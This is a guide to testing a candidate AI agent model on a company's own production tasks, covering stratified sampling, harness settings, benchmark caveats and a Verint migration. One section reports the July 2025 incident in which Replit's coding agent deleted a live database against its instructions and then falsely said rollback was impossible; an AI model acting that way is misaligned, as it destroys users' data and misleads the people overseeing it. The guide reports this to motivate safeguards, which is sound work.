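# Testing a new AI model on your own production work before relying on it

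## What the test has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as searches, database queries or payments. It uses the result of each call to choose the next step until the task is complete. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records and write software. The model usually comes from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and every few months one of them releases a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. A company that runs agents then has to decide whether to replace its current model with the new one, when, and for which tasks. It can base the decision on a test with its own production work, meaning the tasks its customers and staff send to the agent.

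The incumbent is the model now doing the work, and the candidate is the new model that might replace it. Both only produce text, so neither can act on a database or a bank account directly. The harness is the code around the model that gives it instructions, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. If the model produces a request to pay a customer $40, the harness passes the request to the payment system, or blocks it if an engineer has written a rule against it.

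A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final state. Its trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the purchase date against the returns policy, calls the payment tool and writes back that the refund is on its way. The customer sees only the last message, but the trace also includes the amount sent to the payment tool, which may be $40 or $400. A clean run reaches the right result by permitted steps, with no unwanted side effects, no false report and no human rescue.

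### One retailer, three decisions

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's agent handles 2,000 tasks a day: 1,400 order queries ("where is my parcel?"), 500 account changes, such as a new delivery address, and 100 refunds. The refunds are the retailer's critical path, meaning work in which a failure causes serious or irreversible damage before a person is likely to catch it. Customers usually write again if they get a wrong answer about a parcel, but they may not report a refund of ten times the right amount.

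The retailer therefore has three decisions to make, one for each task type, because a single decision about whether to switch to the new model would be too coarse. For each type, it compares the candidate with the incumbent on that type alone and chooses full use, limited use or rejection. Limited use for refunds might mean that the candidate handles only those under $50, or that it prepares every refund and a member of staff approves the payment. The retailer could reasonably give the candidate all of the order queries, most of the account changes and none of the refunds.

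The test compares the candidate with the incumbent because the incumbent makes mistakes too. A candidate that gets one refund in a hundred wrong is an improvement on a model that gets three wrong, but the retailer may still conclude that neither should issue refunds unattended. It therefore also needs a minimum standard, which it should write down before the test. Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026), a guide for software teams, recommends that teams decide what the model must get right and how much failure they can tolerate before they run anything, so that a preference for one model does not affect how they interpret the results.

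One argument against splitting the work is that the retailer would have to maintain two sets of instructions and learn the faults of two models. Microsoft gives the example of a team that finds five models, each slightly better at a different type of task, and suggests that paying $0.02 more per task for a single default could be the better deal. For the retailer that would come to $40 a day, which is probably less than the cost of looking after a second model. But this reasoning applies only where the differences are negligible, and Microsoft allows exceptions where they are not. The argument is strong for order queries and account changes. For refunds, the retailer would first have to know that the difference is small, and finding that out is a large part of the test's purpose.

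### Why benchmark scores do not settle it

A provider usually publishes benchmark scores with a new model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The scores are a sensible way to choose which models to test, but they aren't enough for the retailer to decide whether to rely on one, partly because the tasks aren't the retailer's own.

τ-bench, for instance, is about as close to the retailer's business as a public benchmark gets. It simulates customer service, and the agent talks with a simulated customer, consults a database and takes actions such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used its airline tasks to compare 15 models released over 24 months. They kept only 26 of the 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys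 and ambiguous specifications. On the cleaned set accuracy rose significantly for models across the board, so part of what the full benchmark had counted as failure was the benchmark's own fault. And a flawless set of airline tasks would still contain no kettles and none of the retailer's rules on returns.

Benchmark scores also depend on the harness, which can change which model wins. Microsoft compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, on moving a program from version 8 of the Java development kit to version 25. Without additions to the harness, Astra scored 93% and Sonnet 76%. When Microsoft added a migration skill, a package of guidance for that kind of job, Astra stayed at 93% and Sonnet rose to 97%. Sonnet cost $12.71 a run and Astra $67.33. The exact scores are weak evidence because this was one task with five runs per set-up, but a 21-point gain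 from one added package is unlikely to be noise. A company that already had good guidance for its current model could switch based on the first pair of scores and get worse results at five times the price.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), an article on the technology news site VentureBeat, quotes Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box. Kus said that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a new model "just maybe acts differently" inside it. He added that executives often assume a newer model will bring better results, but that it often doesn't. He gave no figures, so this is only an experienced buyer's opinion, but the Java result is consistent with it.

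The remaining problem is that a benchmark usually comes with one overall score, an average that can rise even when performance on one type of task gets worse. The example below uses invented figures.

| Task type | Tasks a day | Incumbent, clean runs | Candidate, clean runs | Failures a day, incumbent | Failures a day, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order queries | 1,400 | 95% | 98% | 70 | 28 |
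| Account changes | 500 | 94% | 96% | 30 | 20 |
| Refunds | 100 | 98% | 90% | 2 | 10 |
| All tasks | 2,000 | 94.9% | 97.1% | 102 | 58 |

By the bottom row the candidate is plainly the better model, since it nearly halves the number of failures. It also fails on five times as many refunds. The average barely registers this because it weights each task type by its share of the work, which is 70% for order queries, 25% for account changes and 5% for refunds:

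change in the average = 0.70 × (+3) + 0.25 × (+2) + 0.05 × (−8) = +2.2 points

The eight-point drop on refunds lowers the total by only 0.4 points. A one-point gain on order queries amounts to 14 tasks a day, enough to offset a 14-point drop on refunds.

Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose a failed order query costs the retailer $1, a failed account change $5 and a failed refund $50. The candidate's failures then cost $628 a day, nearly double the incumbent's $320, even though the candidate has more clean runs and just over half as many failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for much the same reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average.

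In the τ-bench runs, the most recent frontier models broke markedly fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all the models. A language model judged the violations, which Rabanser and colleagues list among the study's limitations. The retailer therefore has some reason to hope that the candidate will do better on refunds, and good reason to count refunds separately.

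### What companies report after a swap

Many companies now send their requests through a gateway, a layer of software between their applications and the model providers, so that they can change models by changing one line of code. The rest of the work of switching is not as simple. In an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system during the previous 12 months without changing the rest of the application.

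Marshall reports that among respondents whose companies had made such a swap, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort, close to a configuration change. The new model performed as well as the old one or better, according to 55%. The other 45% said that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model.

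These figures are self-reported answers to a trade publication, from people who may not have measured the old and new models in the same way, or at all. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes the samples in its June 2026 surveys as self-selected. Earlier rounds give a rough idea of how large the October sample may have been. The June survey in the same series had 101 respondents, and 162 enterprises named a primary platform for their agents in August, according to Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. If the October round was of similar size, between about 50 and 80 people answered the questions about how a swap went. Even a random sample that small would have a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points on either side of the 45%.

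The 45% is also not the chance that a newer, stronger model will disappoint. VentureBeat did not ask why companies had swapped or whether the new model was cheaper, so some of the poor results may come from companies that deliberately moved to a smaller model and got weaker performance, as they expected. The figure also combines companies that gave up on the new model with companies that reworked the application around it, perhaps to their eventual satisfaction. The survey shows that trouble after a swap is common and that repairs often take weeks, but it is a poor basis for predicting how any particular swap will go.

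Some of the repair work arises because an application may depend on instructions, tools and tests that engineers shaped around one model. It may also depend on fine-tuning, which is further training on the company's own examples and does not carry over to a replacement model. Ren Zhang, head of AI product at PayPal, said the company decided to fine-tune less partly because each new model meant repeating the work.

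### What makes a path critical

A company can recover from the expense of weeks of extra engineering, but some failures are of another kind. In a well-documented case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was running a 12-day experiment in building software with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live production database, although its instructions forbade this. According to the agent's own later output, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the deletion happened during a "protection freeze", a period in which nothing was supposed to change.

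When Lemkin wanted to restore the data, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked; Fortune (2025) describes him recovering the data manually. Someone who believed the agent might have stopped trying. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a 20 July post that NDTV carries, and called it "unacceptable".

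The agent also gave explanations, including that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but these are weak evidence about the cause because a model generated them when a user pressed it for reasons. The agent's access is more useful to examine. It had a working connection to the live database, and no person or program checked its delete command before it ran. The prohibition existed only in its instructions. Masad's remedies therefore changed the system around the model: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot touch live code.

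Whether a path is critical depends far more on what the tools can do and how soon a person would notice a mistake than on how capable the model is. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents whose output a person reviews before it takes effect from agents whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

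The retailer's refunds fall on the wrong side of that line. Suppose nobody checks them until the accounts department reconciles payments at the end of the month. At the invented failure rates in the table, the incumbent would make 60 faulty refunds in 30 days and the candidate 300, and much of that money would be hard to get back. The retailer can shrink the critical path by having staff approve large refunds, or by holding payments for a day so that someone can cancel them. The refunds that remain on that path need their own evidence. Microsoft points out that an overall quality score does not measure the risk of destructive actions, and that managing this risk takes evidence about those specific failures, together with safeguards and human approval.

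The retailer samples its past tasks from each type and holds everything except the model as constant as it can. It runs the candidate model on the sample in a setting where no payment or message can reach the outside world, decides whether each run was clean, and works out what it can conclude from that many runs. It then checks how well results on recorded work predict behaviour on live work, and moves the candidate into live work in stages. Refunds come last, after the longest wait.

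## Choosing tasks that represent the workload

The retailer's agent handles about 60,000 tasks in a 30-day month, and a test can cover only a few hundred of them. Many teams start from a "golden" set of cases that somebody wrote or picked because they seemed important. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, moved away from golden sets when it tested Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants manage their stores. According to Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, its engineers stopped trying to anticipate every interaction and now sample real merchant conversations, so that the test set reflects the actual mix of work.

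A hand-picked set is useful for checking cases that people already worry about. But the retailer can't estimate a failure rate from the results, because it doesn't know how often such cases come up. It would need to draw tasks at random from a complete list to do that.

### Building the list

The list has to include every place where the retailer uses its current model. The chat window on the website is obvious, but the same model may also answer emails, correct addresses in a nightly batch and draft refund decisions for call-centre staff. The retailer can check the list against the provider's bill. If the listed tasks account for only 80% of last month's charges, the other 20% comes from unlisted uses.

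Each entry should be a whole task, from the customer's request to the final state, even though logs often store messages and tool calls as separate records. A single call can't show whether the agent handled the task correctly, since a $40 refund is correct only if the customer was owed $40. Sampling calls also gives long tasks too much weight. If an order query takes the retailer's agent two calls, an account change four and a refund eight, refunds are 5% of the tasks but 14% of the calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by its customers' agents, lists this problem among its limitations.

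Anthropic could not reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions. The retailer can easily link its own requests if its harness adds a task number to every call, and it should start doing this well before it needs the logs.

The list will contain duplicates. A customer who presses "send" twice, or a harness that retries after a timeout, creates two records of one task, and the retailer should keep only one. But it should keep separate tasks that merely look alike. If 300 customers ask about their parcels on the same morning, those are 300 tasks, and removing some would make order queries look rarer than they are.

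Personal data is harder. The retailer should swap each name, address and card number for an invented value, and use the same value wherever the original appears, so that the address in a message still matches the one on the order. Blanking out the addresses would ruin requests for account changes, which often contain little else. Some tasks will be impossible to clean, and the retailer should count the ones it drops. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI models on past ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying information and excluded several kinds of traffic, including business accounts and every conversation with an attached file, so they describe their estimates as most representative of the remaining traffic. If the retailer dropped every message with an attachment, its test would leave out customers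 who send a photograph of a broken kettle, most of whom want refunds.

The retailer also has to choose how far back to go. A long window covers more of the year, but Williams and colleagues used one and later suspected that the most recent traffic would have worked better. Suppose the retailer takes the last 60 days, which gives it 84,000 order queries, 30,000 account changes and 6,000 refunds.

### Strata and weights

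The simplest method is to give all 120,000 tasks the same chance of selection. The resulting failure rate is right on average, but a draw of 600 tasks would contain only about 30 refunds. If the candidate fails on 5% of refunds, the retailer should expect one or two failures among those 30, and about one draw in five would contain no refund failures. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the same weakness in checks on classification software, where random sampling is unbiased but gives widely varying estimates when defects are rare.

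At many companies, critical actions are even rarer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible; at that rate, a random sample of 600 calls would include about five. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call without seeing the rest of the task.

The retailer can fix this by dividing the list into strata, groups of similar tasks that it samples and reports separately. Task type is the natural first division. The retailer can then divide each type by difficulty and consequence, using only facts it recorded before the candidate ran, such as the number of items in an order, the number of calls the incumbent needed or the amount of a refund. It shouldn't divide too finely, because each stratum adds runs. Three types, each with two levels of difficulty and two of consequence, make 12 strata, which would take 2,400 runs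 at 200 each. A split is worth the extra runs when a decision depends on it. For example, if the retailer might let the candidate handle refunds under $50 but not larger ones, it needs separate results for each group.

A program should pick the tasks at random within each stratum. Nobody should then replace a task because it is confusing or awkward to set up, since confusing requests are part of the work. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies, keeps ambiguous specifications for this reason and criticises other agent benchmarks for using completed work with well-specified requirements.

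Screening can make a sample less representative of the traffic it came from. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) drew 20,000 sessions with coding agents, roughly the same number from each day, and found that 14,603 concerned code. From these they chose 300 that matched the overall mix of work, then kept 129, partly because they distinguished strong agents from weak ones. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, and the mix of topics stayed close to the original. But tasks that separate agents well are probably harder or easier than typical tasks of the same kind, so a score on the 129 doesn't estimate the failure rate in the original traffic.

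Suppose the retailer now draws 200 tasks from each of its three types and runs the candidate once on each task. The failure figures below are a new invented set.

| Stratum | Share of the work | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order queries | 70% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.70 points |
| Account changes | 25% | 200 | 6 | 3% | 0.75 points |
| Refunds | 5% | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.25 points |
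| All work | 100% | 600 | 18 | | 1.70% |

Dividing 18 failures by 600 runs gives 3%, which is far too high as an estimate for the whole workload. Refunds make up a third of the runs and only a twentieth of the work. The stratified estimator corrects this by multiplying each stratum's failure rate, p, by its share of the real work, W:

overall failure rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ = 1.7%

The calculation may be easier to follow in whole tasks. Each order query in the test represents 420 in the list, each account change 150 and each refund 30. The 18 failures therefore represent 840 + 900 + 300 = 2,040 failures among 120,000 tasks, or 1.7% again.

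The estimate would come out differently with another draw. Its standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate through the luck of the draw, and with n runs in each stratum it is

standard error = √[ W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + W₃²p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃ ]

For the retailer, this comes to about 0.6 percentage points. The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a dozen of the refunds concern one recalled kettle, they may all fail together, which would make the true uncertainty larger. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, uses the standard stratified estimator with several of its sampling methods.

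Oversampling refunds makes the estimate of the overall failure rate slightly less precise. With the same failure rates, a plain random draw of 600 would have given a standard error of 0.53 points for the overall rate, against 0.58 for the equal split. But the standard error for refunds alone falls from about 4 points to 1.5. That's worthwhile for a retailer that decides on refunds separately and has little use for the overall rate. Whether 200 refunds are enough depends on what the retailer wants to claim about them.

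Stratified sampling can help considerably when the question is about the rare class. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a language model that finds passages about wages in notes of conversations with firms, where most paragraphs are about something else. The researchers sampled 60 paragraphs from each of 10 strata, weighted the results and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The estimates varied less than those from plain random sampling, and the variance of estimated recall (the share of true wage passages that the model finds) was almost three times smaller.

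### How the list itself can mislead

The standard error covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling tasks at random. If the list you sample from leaves out part of the work, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate for the tasks on the list, but not for the whole workload.

Logs contain only the work that people trusted the incumbent with. Call-centre staff who have seen it mishandle orders paid partly by gift card will deal with those orders themselves, and the logs will then make the incumbent look better than it is. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, had a similar problem in an experiment with 57 software developers. It randomly assigned each task the developers submitted to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR concluded that it was missing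 the tasks on which AI would have helped most and had probably underestimated the speed-up. The retailer can look for its own missing tasks in the queue that staff handle by hand. These should form a separate stratum, included in the overall rate only if the retailer plans to give that work to the agent.

Abandoned tasks are easy to lose as well. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, builds its internal test suite by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it. The advantage is that each task comes with a known solution, but this method misses requests whose output the developer threw away. METR saw a similar problem when some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

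The retailer should therefore build its list from the requests it received, including those the customer abandoned halfway. It can't assume that these were all failures. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of its coding agent by reason. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, but in 7% the users already had enough help to carry on alone.

Old failures create the opposite problem. They tend to accumulate in test sets because engineers save the cases where the incumbent made a bad mistake. Suppose that both models fail on a random 5% of refunds, and that the test set consists of refunds the incumbent got wrong. The candidate will get 95% of them right, compared with the incumbent's recorded score of 0%, but the incumbent would also get 95% right if someone ran it again. Real failures are less random than this, so the effect is usually smaller,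 but the retailer should still rerun the incumbent instead of relying on its recorded result. Past failures are also a poor guide to overall trends. Williams and colleagues tested prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, those prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time.

A list from September and October also misses seasonal work such as Christmas returns. If the retailer expects refunds to rise from 100 a day to 400 in January and all other work to stay the same, it can keep the failure rates from the test and change the weights. Refunds would then be 17% of the work, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.7% to 2.1%, and failed refunds would go from 5 a day to 20. This assumes that January refunds are no harder than October ones, which is doubtful when many customers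 are returning gifts that somebody else paid for. If the retailer still has last January's logs, it should draw a stratum from them.

Finally, a better model can change what people ask for. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports on developers at 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026, when two much stronger coding models came out. Simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%. The shift towards harder work began after a lag of four to six weeks. Anthropic separately analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months.

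Both companies sell these tools, and neither result separates the model's effect from other changes. Software developers also have more room to attempt ambitious tasks than a customer tracking a parcel. Still, customers who find that the agent settles simple refunds may start bringing it disputes, and a sample from before the switch can't include requests that nobody had yet thought of making.

### Tasks to add by hand

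Random sampling will also miss rare tasks that are too important to leave untested. The retailer should collect these in a separate challenge set. It might contain orders paid with two gift cards, a reconstruction of every past incident that cost real money, and refunds from the last day of the month, when the accounts department closes its books.

The results of the challenge set must stay out of the estimated rates. If the retailer added 40 challenge tasks to its 200 random refunds and the candidate failed on 12 of them, the refund failure rate would appear to rise from 5% to 9%, even though performance on ordinary refunds had not changed. Challenge results should instead be reported as a count, such as 28 of 40 handled cleanly, with the 12 failures listed. If the candidate repeats even one failure from a past incident, that may be enough reason to keep it off that kind of task. A challenge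 case that also turns up in the random draw stays in both sets, because it was selected for the sample by chance.

The retailer can include month-end refunds in the overall rate only if it knows what share of all refunds they make up and samples them at random. If they make up 10%, for example, it can treat them as a separate stratum and give their result a 10% weight. It can't weight past incidents this way, because it chose them for having gone wrong.

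### Testing on fewer tasks

Running hundreds of agent tasks is slow and expensive, especially for a team that repeats the test after every change. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied how much of a test set such a team can skip. They used a 519-question benchmark for an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. A full run takes about three hours. They had 574 historical runs, and used the earlier 287 to set up several methods of choosing questions and the later 287 to test each method. They measured the average gap between the pass rate estimated from a subset and the pass rate on the full benchmark.

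Random sampling was the baseline. A second method, caching, skips questions that nearly always pass or nearly always fail and reuses the expected verdict. The fixed subset sorts the questions by difficulty, cuts them into equal groups and keeps the middle question of each group. Adaptive testing picks each question in the light of the results so far, much as some computerised exams do. The fixed subset and adaptive testing both rely on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, it gives every run an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates the chance of a pass as

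chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A more detailed version gives each run several abilities, since an agent may be good at finding data but bad at analysing it.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset by difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
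| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

The best adaptive method came within 1.03 points of the full score with 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run. Caching did worst, with an error of 1.54 points even when it ran 69% of the benchmark. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) also found an advantage for adaptive selection. On a public set of software problems, five well-chosen tasks gave an average error of 0.048, compared with 0.063 for five random ones.

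She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subsets. A team builds such a subset once and can run all its questions in parallel, whereas adaptive testing needs each result before choosing the next question. Running the same questions every time also lets engineers see which ones a change has broken. These advantages seem to justify about 0.4 points of extra error. The subset also remained accurate on 299 runs of five other families of agents, with different harnesses and model configurations, averaging 1.47 points of error at 200 questions.

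The retailer should be careful about borrowing these numbers. The errors measure how far a subset's score is from the score on all 519 questions, which Meta's analysts wrote. They don't show how close that full score is to performance on live work. Random sampling also looks more accurate here because 200 questions are a large part of 519. If the 200 were drawn from an unlimited supply of similar tasks, the average error would be about 2.3 points instead of 1.79. Finally, She and Lin did not measure how often a subset would miss a harmful change, which a team responsible for a critical path most needs to know.

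The fixed and adaptive methods use earlier runs to estimate which questions are hard, but different questions may be hard for a new frontier model. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns that small, carefully chosen subsets lose accuracy on entirely new model architectures, and She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any material change of model. The transfer to other agents is some evidence that difficulty carries over, but a random draw within each stratum does not depend on that assumption, so it is safer for the first decision about a candidate. A fixed subset makes more sense later, for routine checks after small changes.

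### Refreshing the set and keeping part of it unseen

A test set goes out of date as the work changes. Cursor refreshes its suite every few months, and Jain reports that the tasks have roughly doubled in lines of code and number of files since the first version. Microsoft advises teams to rerun their scenarios when models, prices or the agent's software change, and as often as they can act on the findings. The retailer could reasonably draw a new sample of tasks every quarter, and an extra one after introducing a new returns policy or tool. It could draw another a month or two after switching models, because customers may have begun to ask for different things by then.

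Scores from different versions of the test set aren't comparable, as Cursor warned in May 2026 when it moved to harder problems. If the candidate scores 94% on the new set and the incumbent scored 96% on the old one, the candidate's score may be lower only because the new tasks are harder. To compare the two models, the retailer has to run both on the new set.

The retailer should also hide part of each draw from the people who write the agent's instructions. An engineer who reads ten failed refunds and adds a rule for each will raise the score on those ten, perhaps without helping the next thousand. Shi and colleagues measured how much feedback on particular tasks can raise scores on the same tasks. They gave coding agents advice based on the grading of their first attempts and let them revise the work. Scores rose by 10 points on average across 19 combinations of model and harness, and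 by 19 points in the best case. The improvements were real, and the study was meant to find out whether the advice was useful. But nobody could use the revised scores to predict how the agents would do on new tasks without that advice.

The retailer could draw 300 tasks from each stratum, give 100 to the engineers and lock away 200 for the decision. It should split them by customer, so that requests about the same order don't end up in both sets. Someone outside the engineering team should run the locked tasks and give the engineers only the totals. The engineers will eventually need to see why a locked refund task failed. That task then moves to the open set, and a new randomly chosen task replaces it before the next test.

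## What to hold fixed and what to vary

Every run tests a model and its harness together. If the retailer runs the incumbent in its production harness and the candidate in the provider's demonstration app, it can't tell whether a difference in refund results comes from the model or the harness. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for each combination of model and agent software. Kus, of Box, told Marshall that the harness probably causes the largest differences in results and that the choice among current frontier models matters less. Box now tests combinations of harness and model.

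A test result therefore applies to one configuration. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim requires measuring the exact configuration in use, and that changing the prompt, policy, model or tool means retesting whatever the change affects. The retailer can give each configuration a version number and have the harness record it in every trace.

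### What to record and freeze

The table lists the settings that most often differ by accident. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and providers use tokens to measure how much a model reads and writes.

| Setting | What to record | How it can create a false difference |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact dated version of each model | The provider updates the model behind a general name halfway through the test |
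| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions | Engineers wrote it to correct the incumbent's mistakes |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's name, description and fields | One model gets a clearer description of the refund tool |
| Reasoning effort | How much work the model may do before it answers | One model runs at "high" and the other at a lower default |
| Token and time limits | The maximum output and duration of a run | The model that writes more runs out partway through |
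| Retry rules | Which errors trigger a retry, and how many | One model gets three attempts at a failed call and the other gets one |
| Safeguards and fallbacks | Refusals, blocked requests and the model that actually answered | A filter blocks the candidate, or passes the request to a weaker model |
| Computing resources | Memory, processors and the provider's request limits | A new account with a low limit slows down the candidate |

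Identical settings aren't always possible or fair. One provider's "high" reasoning effort doesn't correspond to another's, so the retailer should use the setting it would pay for in live work and record the cost and time of each run. Some models also lack settings that others offer. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero where they could, but the reasoning models in their study didn't allow this and ran on their providers' defaults. Even at zero, results can vary between runs because of rounding and the load on the provider's servers.

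Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides measurements for the last row in the table. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, changing only the computing resources available to each task. The strictest of six set-ups stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest set-up, a difference larger than the gap between the top models on many leaderboards.

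Extra resources mainly prevented crashes, up to three times the recommended amount. The share of tasks with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task with a tight memory limit, some models start by installing many software packages and run out of memory before they write any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The memory limit can therefore change which model scores best.

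The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. A customer-service agent needs even less memory than a coding agent, so this setting is probably less of a risk for the retailer. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the provider's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it did not measure the effect. It advises doubting any leaderboard gap below 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched.

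Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method, running the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. The remaining errors are largely refusals and outputs that exceed the token limit, so it is worth counting these separately in the retailer's results.

For the retailer, throttling is more likely to be a problem than memory. Suppose both models would handle 95% of refunds cleanly if no runs were interrupted, but the provider's request limits stop 0.5% of the incumbent's runs and 6% of the candidate's. The incumbent would score 94.5% and the candidate 89.3%, a gap of about 5 points even though the models are equally good at handling refunds.

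The retailer should count such failures separately and decide before the test how to treat them. It can reasonably repeat a run that failed because the test account had a lower limit than the live account. But a run in which the candidate takes so long that the customer's chat window closes counts as a failure, because the same thing would happen in live work. The rule must be the same for both models.

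Alternating between the models task by task over several days also helps, because a slow afternoon then affects both. Before comparing the models, the retailer can run the incumbent twice on the open tasks with identical settings. If the two rounds differ by 4 points, a 4-point lead for the candidate is little evidence that it is better.

### Two fair comparisons

Holding the system prompt fixed favors the incumbent, because the retailer's engineers shaped the prompt around that model. But if they rewrite it only for the candidate, the test favors the candidate. The retailer needs two comparisons, one with the prompt unchanged and one with a prompt adapted to each model.

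With the prompt unchanged, the test estimates what would happen if the retailer switched models tomorrow and changed nothing else. That's useful to know if the provider might withdraw the incumbent at short notice. For the adapted comparison, the engineers spend the same limited effort on each model, perhaps two working days, using the 100 open tasks from each stratum. They can change the instructions, the examples and the wording of the tool descriptions, but not the agent's permissions or the standard for a clean run. They freeze both prompts before anyone runs the locked tasks.

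Here is an invented result for the 200 locked refunds:

| Prompt | Incumbent, clean runs | Candidate, clean runs | Candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 190 | 184 | −3 points |
| Adapted, two days for each model | 193 | 194 | +0.5 points |

The candidate is worse than the incumbent as a direct replacement and about as good after two days' work. If the retailer had compared the adapted candidate with the original incumbent, it would have seen a 2-point lead, but 1.5 points of it would have come from improvements the incumbent could have had too. The remaining half-point is a single refund, far too little to base a decision on.

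### How Verint replaced a model

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration at Verint, which makes software for customer-service centres. Verint's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions, mostly to help staff while they deal with customers. The service gives the model a question and a ranked set of source texts, and the model must answer from those texts alone, with citations, in a structured format called XML. The model can also flag that it can't answer, which Verint prefers to a confident wrong answer. The service ran on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model that was approaching its withdrawal date.

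Verint's procedure has six steps:

1. Choose candidates that meet the company's rules on privacy, bias, licensing and cost.
2. Eliminate those that can't reliably follow the required output format.
3. Measure correctness and the rate of "I don't know" answers against the current model, on each test set.
4. Eliminate candidates that are less correct, noticeably slower or much more likely to decline a question.
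5. Check the style of the remaining answers, and if necessary adjust the prompt and test again.
6. Choose one or more models that cover every region and type of input, using price and quality to decide between them.

Eleven models passed the first step. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models then failed because they couldn't produce the XML consistently. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similar problem, but the team quickly fixed it by adding examples of correct output to the prompt. A company that allows such a fix for only one model risks rejecting the others for a fault that takes ten minutes to repair.

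Amazon's Nova Micro and Nova Lite and Google's Gemma 3 27B also failed on correctness, which Casey and colleagues measured with an automatic grader, corrected for its errors against human judgements. Nova Micro was clearly worse than the old model on Verint's own questions, by about 9 points. Nova Lite and Gemma scored slightly higher than the old model, but the 90% intervals around their results included a decline. The team eliminated both because it couldn't be confident that they were better, which is a stricter standard than step 4 states. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that their small test sets may have led them to reject some models unnecessarily.

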